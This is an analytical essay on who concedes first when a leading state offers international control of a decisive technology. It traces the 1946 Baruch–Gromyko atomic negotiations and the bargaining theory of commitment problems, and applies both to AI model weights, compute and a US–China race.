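# Who gives up what first: sequencing a technological leader's offer of international control, from the atomic bomb to AI

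## What is the sequencing problem?

The sequencing problem is the dispute over who gives up what first when a state offers to place a decisive technology under international control. It arises when neither that state nor its rivals trust the other side to finish the deal. The best-known case is the atomic bomb. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered to stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once an international control system was working. The Soviet Union replied five days later that states should ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first, then settle the controls. Both governments said they wanted to eliminate atomic weapons, but neither accepted the other's order of steps.

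The same difficulty can come up with any decisive capability, meaning a technology that would let its holder coerce or defeat rivals who lack it. The leader is the state that alone has the technology or is ahead in it (with AI, the term also covers the state's firms), and the follower is the rival that lacks it or is behind. Internationalizing the technology means moving it from national control to the control of several states together or of an international body. This takes time, so proposals usually divide the transition into stages, each of which the parties must complete before the next begins.

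### The atomic case in outline

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb became public in August 1945 with the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and lasted until the first Soviet test in August 1949. In December 1945 the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers proposed a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), and the UN General Assembly created it a month later to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses.

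In March 1946 a US government committee and its scientific consultants completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UNAEC, turned the report into the official US offer, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), and added punishments for violators that no UN Security Council veto could block. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a draft treaty that would have banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy their stocks within three months of its taking effect.

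At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote didn't settle the matter because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains.

### Three questions

Any offer of international control leaves three questions to settle: when the leader hands over control of its technology, what the follower must give up before then, and who judges whether a step is complete.

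The two sides of 1946 differed on timing as well as order. Baruch set a condition for the American handover but no date. Bomb-making would stop, and the international authority would receive the full know-how, once a control system was in "effective operation" and the punishments were in place. Gromyko's draft had a date and no such condition. Under a condition, the follower risks that the leader may never be satisfied it has been met. Under a deadline, the leader risks having to act before there are any controls. Baruch also had a reason for not handing over early, since the transfer itself could help a follower get a bomb sooner. He told the commission that another country might need several years to build one from nothing, but perhaps only twelve months if it seized one of the plants that the authority would by then be running on its soil.

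The follower has something to give up even though it lacks the technology. In 1946 the Soviet Union had two things at stake, the secrecy of its territory and its own bomb programme, which Stalin had made an urgent priority in August 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these years for lessons about AI, point out that Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States revealed nothing comparable. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have walked out partway through, having lost very little. If the Soviet Union had walked out, it could not have taken back the information it had already revealed.

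Somebody also has to declare each step finished. The UN resolution that created the UNAEC told it to work in separate stages, each of which had to succeed before the next began, and Baruch applied the same principle to the transfer of control. This rule gives great power to whoever decides what counts as success. The governments understood this before the talks opened. According to the US Department of Energy's official history, *Negotiating International Control*, Moscow accepted the American proposal for a commission on condition that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. The Soviet Union had a veto there, whereas most members of the General Assembly were closer to Washington. If the leader judges, it can put off its own concessions indefinitely. If a follower has a veto, it can block a finding that it has cheated. An international majority can also be biased,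 if its members favor one side.

A better order of steps might not have saved the atomic talks. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined: mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. Forty years later, in a passage that the Wilson Center quotes, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. The case is therefore good evidence of what the sequencing problem looks like, but much weaker evidence of what happens when both sides want a deal.

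### What an AI leader holds

A bomb is an object, and the plants that make bombs are large and immobile. The AI equivalents need some explanation.

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A firm can therefore sell a model's answers to millions of people while keeping the weights to itself, or it can publish the weights and permanently lose control of them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, defines compute as the chips, data centers and electricity that an AI developer runs. The developer divides this stock among serving customers, training stronger models and safety research, so using more for one leaves less for the others. Compute is awkward to hand over or lock away because the same chips do the ordinary commercial work.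 "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models, those that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

In December 2026 the leader is the United States, whose firms build the most capable models. The follower is China, whose best models are some months behind.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) surveys the disagreement over whether frontier AI is, or will become, a decisive capability. Some writers think that the first state to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could take over the world, or could neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missiles. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage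 to make any lead short-lived. Even if the sceptics are right, the sequencing problem would still arise, because a follower acts on what it fears the leader can do. The paper makes a similar point about crises, in which even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to attack.

### Handing over, sharing benefits, restraining use

Proposals that sound alike can ask very different things of the leader.

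The most demanding proposals have the leader hand over the capability itself. In 1946 that meant the United States would give its bombs and plants to an international authority and no longer have them. An AI leader can hand over its capability without giving it up, because it keeps the original when it passes a copy of its weights to an international body or a rival. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that is also a policy recommendation, makes use of this. In it, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier, so the leader keeps its models but loses its lead.

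Sharing benefits is a smaller concession. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an American company, working with the US government, builds a system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly, and China might also get the previous generation of models or a direct share of the economic gains. The leader keeps its best system throughout. Inspectors go mostly to the leader's facilities because most of the chips are there, whereas in 1946 the first demand for information was made of the follower.

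A leader can also keep everything and promise only to restrain its use. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, giving them less reason to attack before the technology matures. Such an offer leaves hardly anything to sequence because nothing changes hands. The follower has to believe a promise from a state that keeps the means to break it, so Patell and Guest look to research on how states make commitments credible.

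Offers further down this scale require the leader to give up less, but they also protect the follower less if the leader changes its mind. The three questions apply fully only to a handover. Sharing benefits raises them in a milder form, because delivering last year's models late does not expose either side to defeat.

### Why writers on AI go back to 1946

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology for AI. The events of 1946 are especially relevant to the sequencing problem because, as Zaidi and Dafoe describe it, this was a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and when influential people inside the state with the monopoly seriously considered giving it up. The next best case they can find is the interwar attempt to put aviation under international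 control. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's journal, quotes the laboratory's historian Nic Lewis asking whether AI has now reached its September 1945, when people knew of the threat but had not worked out what it implied.

Hatz argues that most authors who compare AI with nuclear technology do not need a close match between the two, though many critics say they are too different for the comparison to be useful. These authors take from the nuclear case a vocabulary for strategic problems, examples of what fails, and some licence to discuss proposals that would otherwise sound absurd. One warning from that case directly concerns the order of steps. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that any AI proposal that locks in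 one country's advantage will look unfair to its rivals.

Zaidi and Dafoe list the differences themselves, and four of them change the sequencing problem in ways that matter.

States controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, so Baruch was offering government property when he offered to dispose of American bombs. AI comes mainly from private developers, who are likely to advance the science whatever governments do, and an American president who made the equivalent offer today would be offering companies' property.

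Knowledge about AI also spreads more easily. The wartime governments closely guarded the details of bomb-making, though physicists everywhere knew the basic science. AI research is international, much of it is public, and the barriers to entry are lower. Baruch could leave know-how among the last things to hand over. An AI leader has less know-how to hold back, so its main bargaining material is weights and compute. Even compute may lose its value, as Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

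Verification is also harder for AI. One state can detect another's nuclear tests and missile deployments without the other's consent, and can restrict the nuclear supply chain without disrupting much other industry. Neither seems possible with AI. Under the Baruch formula, the leader's sacrifice depends on controls that work, so the harder it is to establish that they work, the longer the leader can reasonably wait, and the more the follower will suspect that the leader will never make the sacrifice.

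The last of the four concerns how much is enough. Once a state has a secure second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to retaliate, further weapons add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which more AI stops adding strategic value. With the bomb, a follower could deter the leader without matching its arsenal, and Boudreaux and colleagues think the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after they had become vulnerable to each other's retaliation. An AI follower cannot count on reaching a level that gives it similar security, and the leader has no level above which it can treat the rest of its lead as surplus and safe to trade.

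Not everything on the list makes AI the harder case. In March 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe also judged that the great powers knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow had in 1946, and that their relations were much less zero-sum. That judgement now looks only partly right. Rendall and colleagues report that by late 2026 many Americans had come to describe their country as locked in a race with China, though they themselves doubt that China is racing.

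## In what order did Washington and Moscow want atomic control to happen?

Washington wanted working controls in place before atomic weapons were banned and stocks destroyed, and Moscow wanted the reverse. American officials worked out their order over about nine months, mostly by arguing among themselves, but never settled when the United States would disarm. Moscow set out its order in a draft treaty of eight short articles, which it supplemented in 1947 and partly revised in 1948.

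### Where the American stages came from

Some American officials at first favored a quicker approach. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, proposed seeking an agreement directly with the Soviet Union, and Robert Patterson backed him in the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. Patterson thought this might lead to a proposal to stop work on the bomb. With such a proposal, the United States would have offered a concession before any control body existed.

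President Truman was more guarded in public. On 3 October he told Congress that international talks would seek terms on which countries could safely exchange information, but would not cover how to make the bomb. He did not mention stages, but Leneice Wu's 1972 study for Congress, also called *The Baruch Plan*, traces them to the worry behind his statement, that the talks themselves might reveal how to make the bomb.

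In a joint declaration on 15 November, the United States, Britain and Canada offered to exchange basic science with any country that would do the same, but held back much of the practical knowledge until there were enforceable safeguards. They also explicitly called for the future UN commission to work in separate stages. The Soviet government accepted the wording on stages in Moscow a month later, as its concession in the bargain over the Security Council.

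The wording was ambiguous, since a commission can work in stages without any country disarming in stages. Senator Arthur Vandenberg insisted on a clarification. According to the U.S. State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946), Secretary of State James Byrnes then explained that the stages applied to setting up the international authority and should keep a balance of security among the participating countries. The Soviet Union had agreed to the text without this American interpretation.

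### Reluctant consultants

Dean Acheson's committee, which prepared American policy in early 1946, made the principle a requirement. The committee's consultants, led by David Lilienthal, thought their job was to design a workable control system. In their first draft, they wrote almost nothing about how to put it in place, except that a survey of raw materials must come first. Three committee members pressed for more: Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research; James Conant, the president of Harvard; and General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project.

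Bush wanted stages for a military reason. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so he thought that giving up the American monopoly in a single step would put the Soviet Union ahead. Acheson saw the early stages more as a test. If everyone was "playing pool" at the end of one stage, the authority could go on to the next, but if the first stage revealed bad faith, the process would stop there. He also expected crises with Moscow unrelated to atomic energy, any of which could wreck the plan halfway. Groves wanted the stages spelled out as explicitly as possible so that Americans could see where they would stand if somebody double-crossed them.

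These reasons don't all support the same schedule. A test can be short, because a country fails it as soon as it refuses to let in surveyors. Bush's reason applies for as long as the Soviet army is larger, even if the Soviet Union behaves honestly. Bush seems to have seen that the stages had to reassure the other side too, since he wanted them clear enough to make the plan acceptable abroad. He and Acheson agreed that the American negotiator should work out the details.

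The consultants disliked the idea of writing a section on stages. They had no illusions about the Soviet Union and accepted that the change had to come in orderly steps, but they thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan. They would have preferred the stages to emerge in the negotiations rather than appear to be an American proposal. According to Wu, they gave in partly because someone else would write the section if they refused, and they agreed to treat the subject only in a "speculative way".

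### What the plan fixed and what it left open

The section they added, which appears in full in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, divides the steps of the transition into two kinds. Some must happen in a particular order or the system will not work. The order of the others can be negotiated, because the controls would work equally well under many different schedules.

The main fixed step was control of raw materials, which the consultants called "an essential prerequisite for all further progress". An authority that doesn't know where uranium comes from cannot tell whether somebody is diverting it. So the authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and bringing it under control, which would require access to other countries' territory. It would also set up laboratories and planning boards early on. The consultants thought it might need to start keeping accounts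 of the operations of American production plants, which would have been a real early concession by the United States. Baruch did not repeat that suggestion in his speech.

Nearly everything that made the United States the leader was open to bargaining. The consultants listed its uranium supplies, the Oak Ridge and Hanford plants that made atomic explosives, the finished bombs, the stocks of explosive material, and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They accepted that the United States could not keep its monopoly over these indefinitely. The treaty might tie a transfer to a number of years, or to a milestone such as the authority having raw materials under effective control.

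The consultants thought the order of these steps could decide whether countries accepted the controls, but would not affect whether the controls worked. This is sound as engineering, but it was politically awkward because the plan's first step would have required the Soviet Union to give up both its secrecy and control of its uranium. The Soviet Union couldn't build a bomb without uranium. The United States would also have submitted its uranium to the authority, but it already had bombs.

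The consultants also treated materials and information separately, because a failed deal would affect them differently. Plants and stockpiles would take time to transfer and would stay on American soil until the United States handed them over, so it would still be in a "favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition. Information could not be taken back, so the consultants proposed releasing it in stages. The UN negotiators would get enough theory to understand the problem. The authority would receive more when it opened, but would learn about weapons only when it was ready to do research on them.

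The consultants could not say how much the early disclosures would help a rival. Theoretical knowledge might shorten a bomb programme by a year or so, or might make no significant difference. To show that the risk was modest, they compared their list with the work of seven scientists on a committee that had sorted the bomb project's secrets in late 1945. The committee had considered what the United States should publish for its own good if there were no international control. Everything the consultants wanted to disclose at the start was either already public or in categories the committee was willing to release immediately or eventually. The consultants also warned against too much caution, since an authority without information might never begin to function.

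Acheson's letter sending the report to Byrnes addressed the most sensitive point, which was when the United States would stop making bombs. The plan, he wrote, did not require it to stop when it proposed the plan, or even when the international agency opened. It would have to stop at some stage, but the American government would decide when, based on its own security and the state of the world. The letter was public, and Soviet diplomats used it for years. In a United Nations General Assembly debate after more than three years of talks, another delegate complained that the Soviet representative had again quoted it out of context.

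### What Baruch left undated

Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, added little to this. He wanted the treaty to fix the stages or set a procedure for moving from one to the next. But apart from an early start on raw materials, he did not say how many stages there would be, how long they might last or what each would contain. The United States would yield control of its own activities "to the extent required by each stage", so a follower could not know what it would yield, or when, until the stages were written.

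Two American memoranda followed. In the first, the delegation wanted the treaty to specify when, and on what conditions, it would become illegal for nations to possess or make atomic weapons. The delegation did not propose a date or a condition, and it did not address the disposal of existing bombs. The second added nothing on the subject. Wu concludes that the American position on stages never became more detailed than the consultants' report.

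The delegation was no clearer in private. On 22 August, more than two months after the offer, it met the American officers on the UN's Military Staff Committee, a body of great-power officers that advises the Security Council. John Hancock, one of Baruch's associates, said the delegation would probably have to present something on stages within three or four weeks, and asked the officers for ideas. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made "no definite commitment to destroy" its bombs, and he considered it dangerous that the public seemed to think it had.

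The U.S. State Department notes of the discussion record several views on what should happen to the bombs. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another of Baruch's associates, doubted that other countries would accept this and suggested American trusteeship at first, then possession by a UN force, then destruction. General Lemnitzer worried that if the international body had no bombs, a country that secretly built some would gain enormously. A civilian adviser replied that a world with bombs in it would have very little warning of an attack. General Ridgway thought the United States should dispose of its bombs only after all nations had shown good faith through every stage.

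Groves thought the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. If control was in "effective operation" only at the end of them, the United States could have kept making bombs into the 1950s without departing from its own plan.

In July Truman had already written to Baruch that the United States should not under any circumstances "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world "can't arm against us". This condition is demanding because inspectors may be able to establish that a country is not building bombs, but can hardly establish that it is unable to, particularly under a plan that would spread atomic knowledge and place the authority's plants in several countries. Baruch took a similar position in public, asking in an October speech why America alone should "be asked to make sacrifices" for the sake of good will.

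### Wallace's objection

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce and a former vice-president, also criticized the missing timetable. In a letter to Truman dated 23 July, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946), he asked for a treaty with "a definite sequence of events" and warned that the talks were heading for deadlock. He objected that the American stages would require other countries to reveal their uranium and give up military research at the start, while the United States kept its technical knowledge until it was satisfied with the controls.

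Wallace asked Truman to imagine that the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and long-range bombers and the United States had neither. He listed continued bomb production among the American actions that must make the country's talk of peace look insincere. According to *Wallace Again*, a September 1946 news report in Papers Past, he wanted an accord even though the Soviet Union might prefer to stall until it had caught up, a risk his critics would not accept.

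The Commerce Department published the letter on 18 September, when it seemed about to leak. Two days later Truman, under pressure from Byrnes over Wallace's wider criticism of American foreign policy, demanded Wallace's resignation. Baruch also wanted a retraction. By Baruch's account in The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire*, Wallace admitted in conversation that he had been wrong because he was not fully informed, but then would not sign a correction that one of his representatives had helped prepare. Baruch published the unsigned statement together with his own memorandum to Truman. Wallace maintained that he had not misinterpreted the facts, according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*.

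Both men were partly right. Baruch's speech had called for the treaty to settle when each stage was over, so the American plan did not leave the United States to decide that alone. Hancock told the officers the same thing in August. But Wallace was right about the timetable, because the delegation had none when he wrote and was still asking for suggestions a month later.

### The Soviet order

Gromyko's draft convention of 19 June 1946 was much simpler. Under article 1, the parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, to ban making and storing them, and to destroy all finished and unfinished ones within three months. The full text is in a Soviet document collection on the Marxists Internet Archive.

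Some later accounts give the deadline as six months instead of three, probably because article 3 gave each country six months to pass laws punishing anyone who broke the ban. The Australian delegation's cable home, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, counted the three months from signature, but in the text they run from the day the convention takes effect.

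The difference matters because article 6 made it hard for the convention to take effect. The Security Council had to approve it, and half of the signatories had to ratify it, including all five of the council's permanent members. The United States could therefore have blocked the convention by not ratifying it. If it ratified and the convention took effect, the United States would have been the only country with anything to destroy, and it would have had three months to do so, before any inspectors were at work. Other countries would have had a further three months just to make bomb-building a crime.

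Gromyko defended this order on principle. In a speech archived in Papers Past, he asked why any country should go on producing and stockpiling atomic weapons if all countries agreed that atomic energy should serve only peaceful purposes. He expected the convention to improve relations and so make the remaining work easier. He also thought that Americans overrated inspection. According to *Atomic Energy*, a late-July report in Papers Past, he told a private committee meeting that no inspection could guarantee peace and that only cooperation among nations could.

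His argument relies on the cooperation that was missing. The Soviet government itself conceded that nothing guaranteed an agreement on control once states had signed the ban. Wu gives several likely reasons why Moscow still insisted on the ban first. It doubted that the Americans would ever destroy their bombs once controls were in place, it probably saw an advantage in delay, and its own atomic project was making progress, though its negotiators may not have known how much. Putting inspection last also protected Soviet secrecy, which itself had military value.

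In June 1947 Moscow supplied some of the missing controls in an outline for an agreement. An international commission would inspect mines and plants periodically, investigate suspected violations and report to the Security Council. States would keep their own plants. The ban still came before the controls, but inspection would now begin at mines and plants simultaneously. The Americans wanted to start with raw materials, where the Soviet Union, as the follower, had most to reveal. Under the Soviet outline, inspectors would have entered Oak Ridge and Hanford as soon as they entered Soviet mines. A majority of the UNAEC thought the inspections too weak to rely on, so simultaneous inspection got little attention.

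### What counts as destroying a bomb?

In the second year of the talks, the argument over order turned into one over the word "disposal". The commission's first report had recommended "disposal" of atomic bombs, meaning that states would take apart the mechanism and put the nuclear fuel to peaceful use. The Soviet Union proposed an amendment that called only for the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons and did not mention the fuel, though its delegates agreed that nobody should destroy the fuel.

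The American delegate replied that the fuel was the real problem. Anyone who has the fuel from a dismantled bomb can build another, so dismantling weapons achieves little unless an outside body controls the fuel. The Soviet delegate insisted that control could not be discussed apart from destruction of the weapons. The group tried to settle the matter with a resolution but couldn't agree on what "destruction" meant.

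The Americans were technically correct that a bomb is not really gone until someone controls its fuel. This supported their preferred order, since the control body would have to exist before disarmament could count. But the same point weakened their case against the Soviet draft. If the United States had dismantled its bombs but kept their fuel, its plants and its experienced staff, it could have rearmed well before the Soviet Union built a first bomb. The three-month deadline would therefore have weakened the United States less than its delegates implied.

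### Who would certify each stage?

The consultants had suggested letting the authority itself certify some of the stages. For instance, it might have to confirm that it had raw materials under satisfactory control before moving on to other work.

At the August meeting Kenney proposed that the Military Staff Committee decide instead when a stage was complete. He thought this had the merit of "retaining the veto", because the committee reported to the Security Council. Meanwhile, Baruch's public demand for punishments that no veto could block was becoming one of the main obstacles in the talks. Kenney's proposal would have let the United States block a finding that a stage was complete, and so postpone its own disarmament, while the Soviet Union was denied a veto over punishment. Eberstadt liked the idea, at least for some kinds of condition. Groves saw a practical difficulty, because the officers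 would have to rely largely on the authority's testimony about technical questions that only it would understand.

In its first report, of December 1946, the UNAEC's majority recommended a single treaty that would contain the whole programme and a schedule for carrying it out step by step. The commission itself would supervise the transition and decide when each stage was complete. This addressed one Soviet worry, because the United States would not make that decision alone. But the commission had just adopted Baruch's proposals without Soviet support, so if it decided by majority, Moscow could expect to lose any close call.

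The commission repeated the passage word for word in its third report, in May 1948, and had still not written the schedule. Its members saw no useful purpose in working out such details before everyone had agreed on the basic principles of control. The Soviet Union would not accept the principles without knowing when the United States would eliminate its bombs. By then the majority had answered only that states should eliminate their weapons once the safeguards in operation clearly gave security to all.

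### The Soviet move of 1948

In the autumn of 1948 Moscow partly relaxed its position on the order of steps. On 25 September it first proposed that the General Assembly recommend a ban on atomic weapons, a control body within the framework of the Security Council, and a one-third cut within a year in the armed forces of the five permanent members. The cut in armies touched on Bush's earlier concern, but equal percentage cuts would have left the Soviet army with the same proportional lead.

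Moscow then offered to conclude two conventions together, one banning atomic weapons and one setting up control, so that both would take effect at the same time. The Marxists Internet Archive's Soviet collection lists this among the offers the United States rejected. At the same session, the United Nations General Assembly backed the majority plan and expressed deep concern at the impasse.

The offer removed the main weakness of the 1946 draft, which was the risk that the United States would disarm and no control agreement would follow. But there would still be a delay between signing a control agreement and having controls that worked. A ban can bind states on the day it takes effect, whereas inspectors need time to find mines, learn their way around plants and build up records. Groves estimated that the full American system would need at least five years. Periodic inspection would have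 been quicker to set up, but after giving up its bombs the United States would still have had to rely for a time on inspections that had barely begun.

Neither side ever agreed a full schedule, so the table follows the documents as far as they go.

| Order | Point reached | What the United States would hold | What the Soviet Union would hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | Talks under way | Bombs, plants and know-how, with production continuing; some theory disclosed | Secret uranium deposits and a secret bomb programme |
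| American | Authority opens and takes control of raw materials | Bombs, plants and most know-how, with production possibly continuing; uranium under the authority | Uranium surveyed and under the authority; no independent supply for a bomb programme |
| American | Later stages, undated | Bombs, and any plants not yet transferred | Possibly some of the authority's new plants on its soil |
| American | Controls in effective operation and punishments in place | No bombs or bomb plants of its own; long practical experience | No bombs; fuller atomic knowledge; a share of the authority's plants on its soil |
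| Soviet, 1946 | Convention takes effect | Bombs for up to three months, with no right to make more | Secret territory, uranium and research, with a duty not to build bombs |
| Soviet, 1946 | Three months later | No bombs; plants, nuclear fuel and know-how | The same as before, still without inspection |
| Soviet, 1947 outline | Control agreement follows, undated | Its own plants, under periodic inspection | Its own plants and mines, under periodic inspection |
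| Soviet, 1948 | Ban and control agreement take effect together | No right to keep bombs; its own plants, with inspection just starting | No right to build bombs; its own plants and mines, with inspection just starting |

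## Why can each side reasonably refuse to go first?

Under either order proposed in 1946, one government would have made its sacrifice and then waited for the other to follow. By then the other would have been in a stronger position, with less reason to keep its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Each government can refuse to go first because it understands what the other would be tempted to do, even if neither is malicious or misinformed.

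### How good bargains fail

The standard account of why rational states fight is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to it. Fearon gives two main reasons why they might still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and an incentive to bluff about it. Or they may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to promise credibly that they will keep to the settlement.

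To isolate the second difficulty, Fearon imagined two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Both would gain from a truce, but without a sheriff neither can rely on the other to keep it. People often keep bargains because they expect to deal with each other again, but that doesn't help here because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. Even where repeated dealings are possible, they have a drawback, as Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), because states that expect to live with an agreement for a long time have more reason to hold out for good terms.

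The same logic can produce a preventive war. Suppose state A is about to become much stronger than state B. A can promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but once it is strong it will have every reason to break that promise. Even if A concedes everything it can now, that may not make up for what B would lose in later years. So B may attack while it still can, even if it doesn't expect A to attack, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies this reasoning to a state close to superintelligence and concludes that this problem adds significantly to the risk of a pre-emptive war.

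In a negotiation over disarmament, the deal itself causes the shift in power. In Fearon's example, Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland in 1939, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more. The result was a war that both governments had wanted to avoid.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this problem. Two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and the territory each holds in one period determines its odds of winning a war in the next. In the model, the states never fight as long as a small transfer changes those odds only slightly. One state gains territory little by little, and no single loss is worth a war to the other. Bargaining can fail if some transfer makes the odds jump, for instance because it gives a state the far side of a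 river or mountain range. The threatened state may then prefer war to any concession.

This is the theoretical case for dividing an exchange into small steps. But in the same model, if a little extra territory greatly improves a state's odds, small concessions can nearly eliminate the weaker side without a war.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that these cases share one mechanism. Bargaining breaks down when the amount one side could secure by force is about to rise by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. In the simplest version, war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake. If both states care enough about the long run, the declining one will fight when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

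Powell applies the same condition to coups and civil wars as well as to wars between states. It also fits arms races, because racing is another expensive way to secure a share. He rejects the idea that states fight because some things cannot be divided. Two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize and avoid the losses of a war, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Powell compares such an agreement to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit but is pointless if the loser can ignore the ruling.

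Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that a rising state can remove the danger by giving up some of its future strength, as states do when they create demilitarized zones or abandon arms programmes. In his model, shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power. International control of the bomb would have been a bargain of that kind. But transferring uranium mines, plants and weapons takes years, and Baruch and Gromyko were arguing about who would be exposed in the meantime.

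### An illustrative example

A deal can fail even though both sides want it. To show how, this example uses invented numbers for how much each outcome is worth to each side.

| Outcome | Worth to the leader | Worth to the follower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides complete the transition to international control | 70 | 70 |
| The race continues | 60 | 40 |
| The follower gives up its part, then the leader stops | 100 | 20 |
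| The leader gives up its part, then the follower stops | 20 | 100 |

Both sides prefer completed control to racing, the leader by 10 and the follower by 30. If the follower goes first, by opening its territory to inspectors and closing its weapons programme, the leader can then finish the deal and get 70, or stop and get 100. If the leader stops, the follower gets 20 when it could have had 40 by racing, so a follower that foresees this will not go first.

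Reversing the order doesn't help. If the leader gives up its capability first, the follower can build its own and be the only side that has it. The follower also gains 30 by stopping the exchange there, which leaves the leader with 20 instead of the 60 it would have had from racing. Neither order works unless the side that moves second faces a penalty of more than 30 for stopping.

Paying the second mover to finish would not solve the problem either. The first mover would have to pay 30 to match what the second would gain by stopping, which would leave the first with 40 instead of 70. That is less than the leader gets from racing and no more than the follower gets from racing. Powell identified the reason. Completing the deal raises the two sides' combined total by 40, from 100 to 140, but once the leader has given up its capability, the amount the follower can secure on its own rises by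 60.

Governments never know each other's preferences this exactly, so a first mover might hope that the other side will finish anyway. If it puts the chance of completion at *q*, going first is worth 70*q* + 20(1 − *q*). Racing is worth 40 to the follower and 60 to the leader, so the follower would go first only if it thought completion at least 40 percent likely, and the leader only if it thought completion at least 80 percent likely.

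The leader needs more trust to go first because it would risk 40 to gain 10, while the follower would risk 20 to gain 30. On these numbers, the American demand that the Soviet Union open up first required less trust than the order the Soviets wanted, so it was not merely self-serving.

However, that conclusion is sensitive to the assumed values. A follower that had shown its mines and military sites to a hostile monopolist might value being abandoned at 0 instead of 20, and it would then need to think completion at least 57 percent likely. The estimate of the leader's threshold could be too high, since a United States that kept its fuel and plants could have rearmed. If that raised the leader's value for being abandoned from 20 to 50, the leader would need only a 50 percent chance of completion, though the follower might reasonably wonder whether such a leader had given up anything.

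A leader may also overestimate the value of racing. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If the race is worth 50 to the leader instead of 60, the leader's threshold drops to 60 percent. Both thresholds also change as the lead shrinks.

For AI, Katzke and Futerman (2024) would dispute the 100s in the table. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, but argue that even the winner of a race would be in great danger. The winner might lose control of the system, and if it kept control, the few people in charge might become too powerful for democracy to survive. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint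 to racing and race only if they expect others to.

If these dangers made sole possession worth less than 70, the second mover would carry out its side of the deal even with no penalty for reneging. Each side would only need to be convinced that the other saw the dangers the same way, and Fearon thought two states should be able to solve that kind of problem by talking. But this holds only for governments that believe in the danger. A leader that is confident it can control its own systems still values sole possession at close to 100, and has good reason to tell its rival that it values it less.

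### What could make the second mover finish?

An outside penalty is the most direct remedy, if somebody can impose it. Baruch's proposed punishments, which no country could veto, might have restrained a Soviet government that was considering stopping halfway, because the United States would have backed them. It is hard to see who would have punished an American government for doing the same, because a leader that still holds a decisive capability is very difficult to threaten once the follower has disarmed.

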